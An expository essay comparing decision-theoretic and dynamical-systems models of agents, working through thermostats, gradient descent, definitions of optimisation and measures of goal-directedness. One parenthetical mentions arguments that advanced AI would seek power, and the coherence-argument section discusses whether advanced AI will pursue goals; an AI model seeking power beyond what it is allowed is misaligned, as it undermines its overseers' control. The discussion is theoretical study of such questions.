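# Agents as expected-utility maximisers and as optimising dynamical systems: when the two models agree

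## What are the two models, and what would it mean for them to agree?

In economics, artificial intelligence and philosophy, an agent is broadly something that acts in pursuit of ends: a person catching a bus, a chess program, perhaps a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Two traditions model agents mathematically. In decision theory, an agent has beliefs about the world and preferences over outcomes, and it chooses the action that best satisfies those preferences on average. Physicists, biologists and control engineers use the theory of dynamical systems, in which they specify a set of possible states and a rule for how one state leads to the next, then work out where the system ends up. This theory has no concept of choice. Both traditions are applied to many of the same examples, and it takes some work to find out whether they describe the same thing.

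A heated room is about the simplest example. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a chapter from an engineering textbook, describes one on a cold morning when it is 50°F outside. The thermostat is set to 55°F overnight and 65°F from 6 a.m. When the room is a little colder than the setting, the thermostat opens a gas valve and the furnace burns. Once the room is a little warmer than the setting, the furnace goes out and the room cools towards the outside temperature. After 6 a.m. the room's temperature climbs to 65°F and then cycles around it.

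We can describe the thermostat as a chooser that prefers a room at 65°F to a colder or hotter one, believes that the room is too cold and that burning gas will help, and so burns gas. We can also describe how heat moves through the house. While the furnace is on, heat enters faster than it leaks out, and while the furnace is off, heat only leaks out. A switch connects these two regimes, so the temperature can only settle around 65°F.

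People have long disagreed about whether the first model applies to a thermostat. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, cite computer scientists who count thermostats as agents and philosophers who do not. They avoid the dispute by asking in what sense a thermostat behaves *as if* it were an agent, which is enough for comparing the two models.

### Expected-utility maximisers

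Decision theory begins with outcomes, the ways things could turn out. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of a room at 65°F and a 1/4 chance of one at 55°F. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action whose lottery has the highest expected utility.

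The numbers need to come from somewhere. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, derived them from preferences between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that they imposed:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
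- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when one mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

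Here $L \succeq M$ means that the agent finds $L$ at least as good as $M$, and $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are also the only differences between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Continuity lets us find the utilities. If a room at 55°F has utility 0 and a room at 65°F has utility 1, we look for the lottery between them that the occupant finds exactly as good as 60°F for sure. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of 65°F, then 60°F has utility 3/4.

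The axioms do rule things out. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised, many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a draw from a hundred tickets of which 33 pay 2,500, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. Now take away the 2,400 dollars that 66 of the tickets would pay under either option. Many of the same people switch, and prefer 33 chances in a hundred of 2,500 to 34 chances of 2,400. Independence forbids the switch, and no utility function over sums of money yields both preferences. (Whether anything forces real agents to obey the axioms is a separate matter.)

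The theorem is about preferences over lotteries. It doesn't describe the mechanism that produces those preferences, which might be a brain, a committee or a printed table, and its formula doesn't include time. It doesn't include beliefs either, since the probabilities in each lottery are given. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts from stronger axioms about preferences between acts and derives both a probability function and a utility function. Decision theorists usually interpret these probabilities as the agent's beliefs.

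Whether the two models agree also depends on what a preference is. If it is only a disposition to choose, then completeness holds automatically, because the agent always does one thing or another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Only the first definition seems to apply to a thermostat.

To bring in time and observation one needs a richer setting, and the standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lays it out in a survey for mathematicians. At each step the world is in some state $z$ that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation $x$, a noisy and partial sign of the state, and takes an action $a$; the world then moves to a new state that depends on the old one, on the action and on chance. The agent has a world model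 with two parts: $p(x \mid z)$, which observations each state produces, and $T(z \mid z', a)$, which state follows from which. Either part may be wrong. Its belief $q_t$ is a probability distribution over states, and an ideal agent updates it by

$$q_t(z) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid z)\sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\,q_{t-1}(z').$$

The sum carries the previous belief forward using the world model. The factor in front of it applies Bayes's rule, giving more weight to states that make the new observation likely. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. The expected-utility maximiser follows the policy with the highest expected utility over whole histories of the world. In the house, the hidden state might be the temperature of every room and the position of every window. The observation is one reading from one sensor, and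 the action is to burn gas or not. Levine considers the expected-utility model's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

### Dynamical systems

In the dynamical-systems model, a state is what you need to know now to predict what happens next. In a simple model of the house, the state is the temperature and whether the furnace is on. The state space is the set of all possible states, and a trajectory is the path the state takes over time. Suppose the furnace turns on at 64°F and off at 66°F, and could keep the house 40 degrees warmer than the outside air if it ran at full burn. Starting at 55°F with the furnace on, the house warms to 66°F, cools to 64°F with the furnace off, and then repeatedly warms and cools between those two temperatures.

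The room's temperature never settles at 65°F. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a chapter summary for a course on feedback, distinguishes an equilibrium point, where the state stays constant, from a limit cycle, which the state repeats for ever. The thermostat produces a limit cycle. Either an equilibrium point or a limit cycle can be an attractor, which is a set of states that nearby states move towards and then stay in. The mathematician Milnor's definition also requires that no smaller closed set attracts essentially the same starting points. Without this condition, the whole state space would count as an attractor of every system.

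The basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system evolves to a given attractor. Complexity Explorer, in *basin of attraction*, compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the same low point. When it is 50°F outside, the basin of the cycle around 65°F includes every starting temperature, since a room at 30°F warms up and a room at 85°F cools down. If the outside temperature falls to 20°F, the furnace can heat the room only to 60°F, so it runs constantly, the room settles at 60°F, and the old attractor no longer exists.

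A perturbation is a change that something outside the system imposes on its state or surroundings while it runs. If someone opens a window for a minute, the room drops to 58°F and the furnace brings it back. If the window stays open, the house keeps losing heat faster, and whether the room recovers depends on the furnace's spare capacity. The textbook uses a car's cruise control to show how much feedback reduces the effect of a perturbation. On a 1% slope, a car with its throttle fixed at the right angle for 65 miles an hour on the flat slows by 5 miles an hour, while a car whose throttle responds to the speedometer slows by about a twentieth of a mile an hour.

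Last, a Lyapunov function is a function of the state that falls along every trajectory until the system reaches the attractor. For the room, one such function is the number of degrees by which the temperature lies outside the band from 64°F to 66°F. If the room starts at 55°F, the function starts at 9, falls to zero and stays there. Lyapunov functions are useful because they can show where trajectories go without our having to solve for them. A theorem in course notes from the University of Michigan applies to a closed, bounded region that no trajectory leaves. If the equilibrium itself is the only trajectory in the region along which the function stays constant, then every trajectory that starts in the region converges to the equilibrium, so the region lies inside the equilibrium's basin.

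A Lyapunov function resembles a utility function with its sign reversed, but that doesn't make the two models equivalent. The Lyapunov function describes where the room goes under its one rule, while a utility function ranks everything that might happen, including the results of actions the agent never takes.

### Three senses of agreement

Someone who says that the two models describe the same thing could be making any of three claims.

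The weakest form of agreement is that the same behaviour admits both descriptions. McGregor and colleagues treat a description by mechanism and a description by goals and beliefs as two explanations of one behaviour, not as rival hypotheses about it. The thermostat's behaviour admits both. If utility is 1 for every minute that the sensor spends between 64°F and 66°F and 0 for every other minute, and burning gas warms the sensor in the world model, then no policy does better than the one the thermostat already follows. But this kind of agreement is too easy to reach. McGregor and colleagues show that every system admits some description by goals and beliefs, though it may be a trivial one.

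A stronger claim is that the system's internal states map onto beliefs and goals. Behaviour doesn't settle this, because two devices could switch a furnace at identical moments, one by the bending of a metal strip and the other by computing the heat flow through the walls. The simple thermostat has one bit of memory, which records whether the furnace is on. If we read "on" as the belief that the room is too cold, then the thermostat holds that belief at 65°F when the room is warming and the opposite belief at 65°F when the room is cooling, even though the reading is the same. Perhaps the bit is instead part of the goal, as a dislike of frequent switching. Without some constraint, we can keep repairing the map like this forever. The usual constraint is consistency over time, which means that the belief the map assigns after a reading must be the one that Bayes's rule gives, starting from the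 belief it assigned before.

The most demanding claim is that both models predict the same behaviour in new circumstances. A textbook example shows how this claim fails for a thermostat set to 68°F in a living room. For months, an observer who thinks "it wants the house at 68°F and knows how heating works" makes the same predictions as an observer who knows the wiring. Then someone lights a roaring fire in the living room. A chooser with that goal and knowledge would discount the reading and keep the furnace running to heat the other rooms. The thermostat shuts the furnace off, and a person working in the study gets cold. One of the textbook's authors has this problem at home because his new ovens stand against the other side of the thermostat's wall. When dinner bakes on a cold day, he freezes in his study unless he resets the thermostat.

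A defender of the chooser model could reply that the goal was only ever to keep the living room, or the sensor, at 68°F, or that the thermostat believed a house has a single temperature. Each of these fits the old records exactly as well as the first guess did, and also fits the evening of the fire. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. But these revisions were made only after the first guess failed, and they can fail in other cases. For example, an agent that wants 68°F at the sensor and knows that tonight's cold will overwhelm the furnace has a reason to start heating early, but the thermostat waits for the reading to drop. One can keep removing knowledge from the imagined agent until the model stops making such mistakes, but by then the agent's world model contains little besides the switching rule, and the chooser model predicts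 well only because it has become a copy of the mechanism.

McGregor and colleagues assume a theorist who knows the whole policy, meaning how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. That theorist learns nothing new about the thermostat from the fire, because the thermostat's responses to its readings never changed. But most observers have only a finite record from familiar conditions, and for them the first and third claims are not equivalent.

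The dynamical model isn't automatically better either. If the second observer had kept only its attractor, "the house goes to 68°F", the fire would refute that as thoroughly as it refutes the goal. The full rule for how heat and switch interact does carry over to the new evening, but only for someone who knows that the fire is next to the sensor.

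## What makes a physical system an optimising system?

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. The definition doesn't mention beliefs or preferences. For example, a house with a thermostat returns to its set temperature after someone briefly opens a window. Most physical systems don't recover like this. If someone moves one ball while several are rolling around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement.

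The definition applies to a whole system, not to a part that optimises the rest. Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. Under ordinary physics, the contents of the chamber evolve into an arrangement that includes a house. If an intruder removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. If the intruder scrambles the atoms thoroughly enough, no builders remain and no house will appear.

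An optimising system defined this way is very close to a dynamical system with one or more attractors, as Flint acknowledges. The definition adds a requirement that the target set be small compared with the basin, and a clause about perturbations. That clause matters when the surroundings change, since we can't tell from the basin for a house with closed windows what happens when one stays open. Some readers of the essay consider the clause redundant, and they are right about changes to the state, because a system that is still inside the basin after a push will by definition reach the attractor.

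### A program that finds the square root of two

Flint's simplest example is a program that looks for the lowest point of $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero at $\sqrt{2}$ and at $-\sqrt{2}$. The program uses gradient descent: at each step it computes the slope at its current estimate and moves some way downhill. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - 0.05 \times 4x_n(x_n^2 - 2).$$

Starting from 1.0, the next three estimates are 1.2, 1.334 and 1.393, and after that each step removes roughly four-fifths of the remaining error. Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 2.0 while the program is running. The slope at 2.0 is 16, so the next estimate is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the run continues as it did the first time. Very little software tolerates such interference. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using, for example, will probably crash the server or make it send the wrong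 page.

Flint's starting set, every number that the computer can represent, is too large. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3.0, the slope is 84, the next estimate is 3.0 − 4.2 = −1.2, and the run ends at the negative root. The target set could include both roots, just as a valley with several low points has several targets. But an estimate of 4.0 leads to −7.2, then to about 64.6, and the estimates then grow without limit.

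The basin is therefore finite, and its extent depends on the step size $\eta$. The estimate jumps to the other side of zero when $x^2 > 2 + 1/(4\eta)$, and it lands further from zero than it began when $x^2 > 2 + 1/(2\eta)$. For a step size of 0.05, these limits are about 2.65 and 3.46. For a step size of 0.01, they are about 5.20 and 7.21, so the program would recover from 3.0 and return the positive root. With a step size above 0.125, neither root attracts even nearby estimates. The program minimises the same function in every case, so the objective alone doesn't determine the basin.

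### Measuring optimisation in bits

Twelve years before Flint's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that starts from the outcome. It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a measure $\mu$ of how large any set of outcomes is. (For a finite set, one can simply count.) We take the outcome $\omega$ that occurred and find what fraction of the whole space $\Omega$ is at least as good. The optimisation power is that fraction's improbability in bits:

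$$\mathrm{OP}(\omega) = \log_2 \frac{\mu(\Omega)}{\mu(\{\omega' : \omega' \succeq \omega\})}.$$

If only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one reached, the optimisation power is 10 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes, which is 2 bits of optimisation because two of the eight are at least that good.

We can apply this to the square-root program by ranking estimates by their closeness to $\sqrt{2}$. Suppose the program stops exactly 0.001 away. The estimates at least that close fill an interval 0.002 wide. If the possible estimates range from 0 to 2.048, that interval is 1/1,024 of the range, which gives 10 bits. If they range from 0 to 4.096, the same answer gives 11 bits.

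The preference ordering is a harder problem than the range. Yudkowsky asks how, after thirty coin flips, we could know that no mind wanted exactly the string that came up. He answers that a claim about what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten our overall description of events, and that there must be no better description that leaves out optimisation. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does.

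Flint's definition needs no ranking, because the target set is whichever states the system reliably reaches. The two accounts also treat luck differently. Someone who hopes for ten heads in a row and happens to get them has achieved a 10-bit outcome by Yudkowsky's measure, but this isn't optimisation by Flint's, because the coins would not have corrected for a disturbance. Yudkowsky expects talk of optimisation to be useful when we can disturb a system and lose track of its intermediate steps, yet still predict a narrow final outcome. That is nearly Flint's criterion, but Yudkowsky's formula doesn't include it. A commenter on his essay pointed out a related gap. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there isn't one, however improbable that outcome would be by chance.

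### Balls, trees, bottle caps and livers

Flint proposes three ways to compare optimising systems. Robustness is how far, and along how many dimensions, one can perturb the system before it stops reaching its target. Duality is how well one can separate the part that optimises from the part being optimised. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while it goes on optimising.

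A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any starting point on the slopes, even if someone changes its position or speed on the way. It doesn't get there if someone turns it into a cube or builds a barrier across the slope. Adding a robot with the goal of bringing the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust along many dimensions, since the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The new system is also fragile in new ways. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. Flipping a different bit might reverse the sign of a calculation and make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead, an outcome that no microscopic change could cause in the valley without the robot.

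A tree is harder to classify. In a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with soil and air, it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling. If someone cuts it off at the base, it can sprout a new trunk, which no machine can do. Yet no part of the tree is the engine. Even the DNA doesn't qualify, because it does nothing without the cell's machinery and every cell has a copy. Changing the shape of the tree's leaves would mean changing the genetic code in all the cells at once. The house with a thermostat, by comparison, has an obvious engine, and anyone can retarget it by turning a dial.

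Retargetability seems to be the measure that comes closest to what decision theorists mean by a goal. In the expected-utility model one can replace the utility function and leave the world model as it was, and the robot has something like this separation. (Some arguments that advanced AI would seek power also rely on retargetability.)

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised the bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions of optimisation based on improbable outcomes. A capped bottle keeps water molecules inside a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, yet it seems silly to call the cap an optimiser. Flint excludes it because the basin and the target set are the same. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, and a molecule placed outside doesn't return.

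We can widen the basin to include states with molecules outside the bottle, but the system still doesn't qualify, because it fails to reach the target from those states. A cap that let molecules in and never out would make the bottle an optimising system, although it would need a power source to avoid violating the second law of thermodynamics. A harder case, with the opposite problem, is a guard who skilfully keeps everyone away from a chessboard but has no interest in putting the pieces back once someone has moved them. If we describe only the board, the guard looks no different from a bottle cap. To recognise the guard's skill, we have to include the approaching hands in the state.

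Filan also asked whether his liver is optimising his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without it and it is hard to imagine a liver that would leave him much richer. Flint replies that the person and the economy together are an optimising system, and that we shouldn't expect to find the optimiser inside it, just as we can't say whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Flint thus avoids calling the liver a money-maximiser. But this makes it harder to translate between the two models of agency, because an expected-utility maximiser must be distinct from the world it acts on, and Flint's definition doesn't specify the boundary between them.

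### Search, control and solvers that answer in one step

One could instead define optimisation by what happens inside the system. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger defended the definition that he and his co-authors had used in their work on learned optimisation, which counts a system as an optimiser if it internally searches through possible plans, policies or actions according to some objective. By this definition, a chess program that examines many moves and scores each one is an optimiser, but bottle caps, valleys, trees and the thermostat are not.

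Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that this leaves out too much. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and steer by fixed formulas, without any search, but it would be odd to group it with bottle caps. Demski distinguishes selection from control. A selection process generates candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them, so only the final choice matters. A control process, such as the missile, takes a single path through the world, so every decision along the way matters.

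The difference between selection and control affects how we measure optimisation in bits. For a selection process, we can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate, because the set of candidates is given. For a controller, we have to imagine what would have happened otherwise, and people may imagine different things. Many systems do both, such as a chess program, which controls one real game and selects among many imagined moves. Its search can only be as good as its model of the game. Demski presents the distinction as rough and admits to still being somewhat confused about it.

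Solvers that answer in one step are a hard case for both sides. Suppose a program minimises $(x-3)^2$ by setting the derivative, $2(x-3)$, to zero, solving for $x$ and printing 3. There is no sequence of improving estimates to disturb, so it is hard to say what evolves towards the target. A defender of Flint can reply that the computer is a physical object and that running the program is a trajectory through its physical states, but this is equally true of a program that prints 3 without looking at the function. If someone corrupts the derivative halfway through, the solver prints the wrong number and never corrects it.

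The solver doesn't clearly satisfy Hubinger's definition either, since it never compares candidates. Demski's discussion seems to class it as control, because when trying out options is infeasible and only the formula for the objective is available, the formula must be used to produce a single good answer. Yudkowsky's measure applies without difficulty, because it depends only on the outcome, and no outcome is better than 3.

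### How large is a small target?

The second law of thermodynamics raises two opposite objections. The first is that all closed systems may be optimising systems, because they tend towards maximum entropy from almost any starting point. Flint answers that almost all possible arrangements of the universe's matter are already close to maximum entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. The second objection is that no closed system moves from a large set to a smaller one if we count arrangements of atoms. For example, when a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed jar, the entropy of the jar increases.

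Part of the solution is to let the system take in energy and give off heat. One refinement Flint suggests is to assume an external power source. The rest of the solution depends on which variables we track. Yudkowsky describes a switch in an unknown position that someone forces to 1. This reduces its possible positions from two to one, and the lost uncertainty has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. We don't care about the photon's state, so we count only the switch's possible positions.

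Whether a system counts as an optimising system therefore depends on how its state is described. Suppose a metal bar is hot at one end. If its state is the temperature at each point, the bar evolves from a vast range of temperature patterns to uniform ones, a tiny subset of them, and it becomes uniform again after someone warms one spot. If its state is the position and motion of every atom, nearly all the states with the same total energy already look uniform, so the target set is no longer a small subset.

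Adding dummy dimensions to a system's state can make a feeble optimising system seem very powerful. If we add a thousand dimensions that each reset to zero at every step, the basin grows to include every combination of their values, while the target set is no larger than before. Flint insists on describing physical configurations, which rules out dimensions that exist only on paper, but not real ones. A program that keeps setting a variable to 0 reduces 256 possible values to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ values to one if it has 64, though the task is no harder. Using the simplest adequate description of the system helps, but two people with different ideas of simplicity may still get different answers, and nobody seems to have shown that their answers must stay close.

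Black holes are a problem even when everyone agrees on the description. Using an example of Ramana Kumar's, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Flint whether a galaxy is optimising for a larger black hole once we add a large one to its middle. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), accepts this kind of conclusion. According to its page *Defining optimization*, attractors do represent optimisers, though dull ones, and agents are the more interesting class. This seems right, because a black hole keeps growing through many disturbances, but no small change would make it collect anything different. On this view, calling something an optimising system implies much less than the word "optimising" suggests.

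### Robustness in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, tried to make these definitions exact in Conway's Game of Life, a simple world consisting of an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Agents and their surroundings are both patterns of live cells.

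A pattern $p$ can be tested in different surroundings by pasting it into another pattern, called a context $c$. The result is written $c(p)$. The pattern $p$ is robust for a target set $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, the game starting from $c(p)$ reaches a state in $P$ at some step. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this holds. A context can also include disturbances that arrive later, such as a glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) that will hit $p$ after fifty steps.

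Many of Flint's examples have counterparts in the Game of Life. A block of four live cells stays put if nothing touches it, like the bottle cap. A deflected glider doesn't return to its old path, so it resembles a satellite in orbit. An eater is a pattern that destroys certain gliders that run into it and then regains its shape, leaving the board otherwise empty. Of these three, only the eater is an optimising system, and it corresponds to the ball in the valley.

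The exact definitions also exposed a mistake. Krakovna and Kumar first counted the empty board as an optimising system because a few isolated live cells added to it die out. They withdrew this when they realised that every finite pattern passes the same test if the added cells are far enough away. Even in this precise setting, they found no clearly correct way to measure the sizes of $P$ and $C$, and so to decide what counts as small. They considered counting patterns and using the length of the shortest program that generates the set, among other measures. They also had to separate the pattern from its context before they could define robustness, which is the kind of division Flint wanted to avoid.

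Krakovna and Kumar's work suggests a tension between two of Flint's measures, retargetability and robustness. A computer built from patterns in the Game of Life can be retargeted by changing its input. But if a stray glider hits the input, the computer reaches the wrong target. A thermostat has the same drawback, because a child might turn the dial. Krakovna and Kumar leave open how general this trade-off is.

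### Goals with no target set

Ngo raised another problem for Flint, which is that some goals have no set of states where the optimiser would stop. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster whatever speed they reach. Flint had met the same difficulty in the liver example, where a bank balance has no upper limit, and spoke there of a continuous gradient. Physics does limit speed, but that limit has little to do with why a traveller at 100 miles an hour is already optimising. Ngo also pointed out that "evolving towards" a target requires some way to tell nearer states from farther ones. If we have to rank all the states anyway, we may not need to separate targets from the rest. He proposed to keep a utility function and add perturbations to it.

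In Dovetail's *Optimization*, Alex Altair takes a similar approach but uses a ranking in place of a utility function. An optimising system is then one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of its states. The ordering need not have an end point, so the definition also covers the traveller. Altair measures a state's position in the ordering in bits, much as Yudkowsky does. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) adds counterfactual optimisation for systems that move up or down the ordering by default. The robot in the valley shows why this might be useful. On a clear slope the ball reaches the bottom without help, so the robot makes a difference only when there is a barrier.

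But an ordering contains less information than the utility function of decision theory. Suppose a house spends one hour at 63°F and another split evenly between 60°F and 65°F. If we know only that 65°F is better than 63°F and 63°F is better than 60°F, we can't tell which hour was better. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that an ordering alone lets us compare trajectories only by something like their worst, best or median state. Lotteries raise the same problem, and von Neumann and Morgenstern needed preferences over lotteries to derive numerical utilities. So we can know which states a system moves towards without knowing how it would choose between risks.

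Whether a system counts as optimising also depends on how the ordering is chosen. Altair's *draft introduction to optimization* (2023) concedes that any path a system followed can be declared to be the ordering, in which case the billiard balls would count as optimising too.

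## If any behaviour maximises something, how can observation show that a system has a goal?

Altair's point that any path can serve as its own ordering has a counterpart in decision theory. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI safety, supposes that we know an agent's whole policy, so that we can say what it would do after any history. Write $h$ for everything that has happened so far and $a$ for the next action, and define

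$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent gets 1 at every step. Any policy that ever acts differently gets less, so the agent's own policy maximises $U$. (If some actions can make the run last longer, $U$ must also give 0 at every step after the agent first acts differently. Otherwise the agent might gain by acting differently once and collecting more 1s later.) A working thermostat maximises a utility function of this kind. So does a broken one that never lights the furnace, since its $U$ gives 1 for every minute that the furnace stays off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that whatever behaviour we see, the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

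Shah rejects the claim some people make that coherence arguments show advanced AI will pursue goals. These arguments hold that an agent who violates axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and in at least one situation certainly does better. A very intelligent agent would presumably correct any such failure that we could notice, so we should expect it to look like an expected-utility maximiser. But the broken thermostat also looks like one, so this resemblance doesn't show that the agent will pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about how advanced AI will tend to develop, but a claim about tendencies is compatible with the construction.

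The construction doesn't make the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty. Most of the theorem's axioms are about lotteries, whereas Shah assumes a policy that leads to one history for certain. Without chance, the axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and a transitive ranking with the actual history at the top is easy to write down. Someone who watches choices between lotteries can also detect violations of the other axioms, such as when people switch in Allais's example with the hundred tickets.

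### The same problem for dynamical systems

The mathematician Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous flow on a compact space has a complete Lyapunov function. A flow moves each state continuously through time, and a compact space is, roughly, closed and bounded. The function never rises along a trajectory, and it falls everywhere except at chain-recurrent states. A state is chain recurrent if one can return to it by following the flow for long stretches with jumps in between, however small the jumps must be.

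For a point that moves round a circle at constant speed, every state is chain recurrent and the complete Lyapunov function is constant. If the point's speed at angle $\theta$ is instead $1-\cos\theta$, it slows down near angle 0 and every trajectory converges there. The function is still constant, because a tiny jump past angle 0 sends the point all the way round again, which makes every state chain recurrent. Angle 0 is not an attractor, because the states just beyond it move away.

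Conley's theorem is therefore more informative than Shah's construction. On a connected space, the complete Lyapunov function varies only if the flow has an attractor smaller than the whole space. If the function varies, we can infer that some states reliably lead to others, although this is as true of a ball in a valley as of anything with a goal. We can learn nothing from the function's existence alone, because every such flow has one.

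In both cases we build the function from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, so it is guaranteed to fit. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* says that the problem doesn't seriously threaten definitions of optimisation, but that a good definition has to clear it up.

### Restricting what utility may depend on

Suppose someone pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. If their utility depends only on the fruit and money they have, they must prefer an apple to an apple and three cents, so no utility function fits if they also like money. But if utility can depend on the whole history, one can fit, because they may like making the series of trades. Expected utility can fit the choices of Allais's chooser in the same way, if "nothing, after turning down a sure 2,400 dollars" counts as a worse outcome than plain "nothing".

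So a claim that a system has a goal is more informative when the utility function is allowed to depend on fewer facts. But too tight a restriction excludes some real goals. For example, a utility function over snapshots of the world can't represent the goal of visiting three cities on one trip, because no single snapshot shows all three visits. The right restriction depends on the system, and choosing it is part of the hypothesis.

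*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) blocks Shah's construction by excluding the system's own actions from the variables that utility may depend on. If utility could depend on those actions, any deterministic policy would get the highest possible goal-directedness score, given a rich enough class of utility functions.

### Penalising complicated goals

Yudkowsky proposes another remedy, which is to attribute a goal to a system only if doing so shortens our description of events. Shah's utility function fails this test because it contains a complete copy of the policy. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound and proposes comparing the lengths of two programs, one that models the system as pursuing a goal and one that models its mechanism.

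Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this kind of comparison into a probability in *Agents and Devices* (2018). An agent, in their scheme, acts to satisfy a utility function. A device just follows a rule from inputs to outputs. In simplified form, the probability that a system with behaviour $b$ is an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid b)=\frac{w\sum_u p(u)\,P(b\mid u)}{w\sum_u p(u)\,P(b\mid u)+(1-w)\sum_r p(r)\,P(b\mid r)},$$

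where $w$ is the prior probability of an agent, $u$ runs over utility functions and $r$ over rules. The weights $p(u)$ and $p(r)$ fall as the descriptions get longer, roughly by half for every extra bit. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that agents are $\varepsilon$-greedy, which means that they take the best action except for a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, when they act at random.

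Suppose a mouse has faced 40 different mazes, each with two exits, and has always taken the exit that leads to cheese. A table of its moves takes 40 bits. If "get the cheese" takes 10 bits, the odds favour the goal over the table by $2^{30}$, or about a billion to one. But a rule such as "follow the smell" might produce the same moves and also take about 10 bits, and then the two explanations tie. The thermostat is classed as a device because its switching rule is already so short that a goal can't shorten the description.

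*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) counts the goals that a policy fits instead of looking for the simplest one. It compares picking a policy at random from all policies with picking a reward function at random and then a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. Although every policy maximises something, policies can still differ in goal-directedness because some are optimal for many more reward functions than others.

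For example, suppose one door leads to a dead end and another to a hallway with three more rooms. If the rewards for the four final rooms are random, the best room is off the hallway three times in four, while a random policy chooses the hallway half the time. Choosing the hallway therefore multiplies the odds of a goal by 1.5, and choosing the dead end halves them. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell policies they had optimised from random ones, in decision problems with ten states and four actions. The most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, and policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed less often. This seems reasonable for typical goals, but an animal that only wants to sleep in the dead end would look aimless.

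### Changing how actions affect the world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) uses interventions to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. Its causal graphs contain ordinary variables. In an example with a mouse and some cheese, these include where the cheese is, which way the mouse goes and whether it eats. Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable, which describes how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mouse's policy, for example, is the mechanism variable for its movements.

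One could test whether the mouse wants cheese by rearranging the corridors so that the left-hand door leads to the right-hand side, and giving the mouse time to learn this. If it wants cheese, it will start taking the opposite door, whereas a clockwork toy that turns towards the smell will keep walking the wrong way. Shah's utility function doesn't help to predict what the mouse will do, because it rewards the old moves.

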